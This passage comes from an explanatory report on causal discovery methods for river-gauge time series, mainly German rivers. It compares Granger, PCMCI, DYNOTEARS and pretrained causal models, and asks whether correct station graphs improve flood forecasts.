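The linear Granger method was the most reliable. CDMI, which measures how a neural network's errors change when an artificial copy replaces an input, did about as well except on chains. Causal Pretraining, shown here in its Transformer version, is a network trained on simulated series to output a graph directly. On ordinary connected groups, PCMCI, DYNOTEARS and Causal Pretraining all scored below the ordering by average flow.

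These scores are optimistic, because Stein and colleagues used the known graphs to choose each method's best settings, including the time resolution. A forecaster without a known graph can't do this. Stein and colleagues also tested only one group of settings for CDMI, so the comparison may underrate it.

A forecaster with a good ranking of possible links still has to choose a cut-off. On ordinary groups of five, the linear Granger method classified 85% of possible links correctly at the best cut-off, but reporting no links at all would have classified 80% correctly. The method's best F1 score, which combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that are reported, was 0.65. If the two shares were equal, about a third of the selected inputs would be wrong.

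With ten stations from two separate river systems, the best general causal discovery method had an F1 score of 0.48. A rule based on a little knowledge of rivers scored higher, at 0.55. It combined size, lag and correlation, and allowed each station only one downstream neighbour.

Larger groups of stations and missing data make the river graphs harder to recover. *SC3D* (2026) found that DYNOTEARS and two neural methods did much worse when the number of stations rose from 10 to 20. *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (2025) reports a best F1 score for a group of ten stations of 0.46 with 20% of the readings deleted and 0.41 with 60% deleted.

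### Splits and rain

The groups with a hidden split were the hardest for most methods. In these groups, the unmeasured river above the split plays the same role as the rain in the earlier two-river problem. River splits are uncommon, and the results for three stations come from only 24 groups, compared with 361 for five stations.

Rain creates the same problem throughout the network, and none of the methods received rain data. A storm can raise the flow at many stations that are not connected. Small catchments usually respond to rain sooner than large ones, so the flow in a small river can be used to predict the flow in a larger one in the next valley. Rain can also hide a real link by raising the flow downstream before the water from upstream arrives. But local rain sometimes helps, because a wave that starts at one station and then passes the others shows the direction of flow.

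The delay between stations adds to the difficulty. Water moves faster when the river is high, so a link's lag changes with the weather, but most of the methods assume a fixed lag.

### Choosing which months to use

Rain confounds some periods more than others, so Stein and colleagues tested whether a shorter record would give better graphs. For the 42 stations in the flood data, they compared the full five-year record with October 2021, when almost no rain fell, and with the 2024 flood.

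| Method | Five years | Dry month | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flow | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Lag of highest correlation | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Linear Granger (VAR) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| PCMCI | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Causal Pretraining | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The linear Granger method did about as well with four weeks of data as with five years. PCMCI did better in the dry month, possibly because there was less rain to create false links, but a shorter record also makes weak false links less likely to pass a significance test. DYNOTEARS needed the larger movements in the other two periods. The best window depends on the method, so a forecaster without a known graph would have trouble choosing the window.

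Fesanghary and Havaldar (2026), in *GRACE*, use many windows instead of choosing one. They studied 12 stations along the Elbe, which form a chain with 11 links. On the full record, a method based on conditional independence tests found all 11 links but also reported 106 false ones, rejecting only 15 of the 132 possible links.

GRACE starts from such a list and trains a neural network with a switch for each candidate link. A penalty switches off links that do not improve the prediction enough. On the full record, this still left 69 false links. The researchers then repeated the procedure on 50 randomly chosen one-month windows and kept the links that appeared in more than 70% of them. This found 9 of the 11 real links and one false link.

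Fesanghary and Havaldar reason that rain produces a particular false link only in some months, while water flows downstream in every month. Their approach resembles invariant causal prediction but checks whether a link keeps appearing rather than whether its strength stays the same. A false link could survive if rain regularly falls on the same two valleys. The test also favors simple rules. If average flow increases at every station along the Elbe, linking each station to the one with the next larger average flow would recover the whole chain, but Fesanghary and Havaldar do not report how this rule performs.

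### Learning to recognise graphs from simulations

Stein and colleagues also trained Causal Pretraining on real examples, using groups of Bavarian stations and their known graphs, then tested it on stations in eastern Germany. Its scores rose on every type of group and were higher than the best other method's on half of the types. The network may have learned what river data usually look like, for instance that most stations have one downstream neighbour, rather than a better general test for causes.

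Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Causal Discovery via Context-Conditioned and Causality-Augmented Pretraining*, trained a newer model, PTCD, on 180,000 simulated series with known graphs. The model also learned to detect where the simulation had overridden a value, which helps it separate influence from correlation. By their description, they adapted the model to rivers using the Bavarian flow records but not the graphs, so the method is practical where no graph is known.

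The average scores over ten types of groups in eastern Germany were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Average flow | 0.73 |
| PTCD, simulated training only | 0.74 |
| Linear Granger (VAR) | 0.78 |
| PTCD, adapted to Bavaria | 0.85 |

The model trained only on simulated data did not generalise well to rivers, and was only about as accurate as sorting stations by size. The adapted model was clearly better than the linear Granger method, including on hidden splits. These were still its weakest groups, with scores of 0.81 for three stations and 0.79 for five. Bavaria and eastern Germany are neighbouring regions with the same kind of network, so this success is little evidence of how well the model would adapt to data from a different field.

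More realistic training data may reduce the gap. In *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery*, Kougioulis, Gkorgkolis and colleagues (2026) replaced 20% of their synthetic training data with series generated by models fitted to real records. The score on unfamiliar climate data rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But those climate series also came from fitted models, so their graphs were known by construction. Real rivers are affected by unobserved rain and changing lags, which such models can leave out.

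Researchers can also get a graph from a pretrained forecaster by examining which inputs affect its forecasts. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) tried this with Chronos-2 and found the graphs noisy. Further training on data from the same domain improved both the graphs and the forecasts, although this doesn't show that the better graphs caused the better forecasts.

### What a wrong graph costs a forecaster

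No published study seems to have estimated graphs for these German rivers, used them to choose forecasting inputs, and scored both the graphs and the forecasts. Stein and colleagues used the flood data only to score graphs. The evidence on how much a wrong graph harms forecasting comes from simulations and from forecasts for other rivers.

A missing link can harm a forecast more than a false one. With five years of six-hourly readings, or about 7,300 observations, the overfitting formula from the stock example implies that ten useless inputs would raise the expected squared error of a linear forecast by about 0.14%. The true increase would be larger because successive readings are similar, but still small. Leaving out an upstream station may remove information that more data cannot replace.

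Some missing links also harm forecasts more than others. In *Causal Local States*, Braun, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) simulated Britain's power grid and removed one true link at a time from the forecasting model. Some removals shortened the period of accurate forecasts at many nodes, while others affected only a few. When several neighbours vary together, one supplies nearly all the useful information, so a forecaster can omit the rest. A score that counts every missing link equally does not show these differences.

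Their own method selects each variable's inputs by forecasting error. They tested it on up to 15 pairs of independent chaotic systems, with 90 variables in total. For each variable, it selected more than 80% of the others from the same system and almost none from outside it. Its forecasts remained accurate for about 1,000 steps, while a model with all 90 variables failed. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of selection, because the researchers had to leave nonlinear terms out of the larger model to fit it in memory. In another simulation, their method kept some nearby variables that were not direct causes, yet forecast about as well as a model given the true graph.

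A correct graph may also do little to improve forecasts, even when the data are sufficient to identify it. *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?* (2026) proves this for a choice between two possible delays. The difference in forecast error between them at each step can shrink toward zero while the evidence from the whole record grows. For example, if the difference is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a record of $n$ steps, its sum over the record is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. With a long enough record, a researcher could therefore identify the right delay with confidence, even though using it would barely reduce the error of each forecast.

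Kirschstein and Sun (2024) ran the closest test on real rivers in *The Merit of River Network Topology for Neural Flood Forecasting*. They forecast flow six hours ahead at 358 stations in the Danube basin, using the previous 24 hours of flow and weather. Their *graph neural networks* pass information between stations along links supplied in advance, which let the researchers compare the true network with a reversed one and with no links at all.

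The scores are Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies in percent, where 100 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Kirschstein and Sun gave more weight to periods with high or rapidly changing flow.

| Links supplied | ResGCN | GCNII | ResGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 84.1 | 83.1 |
| True direction | 82.0 | 84.1 | 80.7 |
| Reversed | 83.9 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| Both directions | 82.7 | 84.8 | 82.8 |

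In all three networks, the true graph did no better than the same graph with every arrow reversed. The reversed graph was not reliably better either, because most of the differences were within the variation between training periods. A simple network that treated each station separately scored 85.4.

One reason is that each station's recent flow and local weather are already good predictors of its flow six hours later. The result also varies with the group of stations. On one of four small parts of the network, ResGCN scored 75.1 without links, 82.8 with the true links and 81.2 with the reversed ones. Links helped there, but their direction made little difference, and the score without links varied widely between training periods.

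The design of the networks may be another reason. *Accelerating Flood Warnings by 10 Hours* (2024) argues that information from distant stations gets lost as it passes through a long chain of neighbours. Adding direct connections between distant stations made its forecasts significantly better than forecasts from isolated stations. This agrees with the earlier result that the useful inputs for longer horizons are often indirect causes. Water that will arrive in ten hours may still be several stations upstream, so a correct graph of immediate neighbours can still be a poor list of inputs. Distant upstream readings also helped in the Delaware River forecasts described earlier.

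In their earlier test of six pretrained models on the eastern German data, Pan and colleagues found that forecasts could be poor in floods even with correct inputs. Each model received 25 days of history and forecast the next five days. For Chronos-2, the most accurate of the six, the error was 1.06 times the typical six-hour change in the history when upstream flow stayed close to its past range. It rose to 1.90 when the flow moved moderately outside that range, and to 5.41 when it went beyond the range by at least the range's full width. Part of the increase comes from the scaling, because a flood after a calm month involves much larger changes than the history does. Pan and colleagues didn't test wrong or missing inputs for comparison, so the results don't show how much the true links helped.

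A false link between two rivers, like any stand-in for a hidden driver, could help or hurt forecasts during a flood. If heavy rain falls on both valleys, the rivers still rise together and the link remains useful, but a cloudburst over only one would cause a false alarm. The 2024 flood data could be used to measure this harm, because the same 42 stations have earlier records for estimating a graph and a known river network for checking it.
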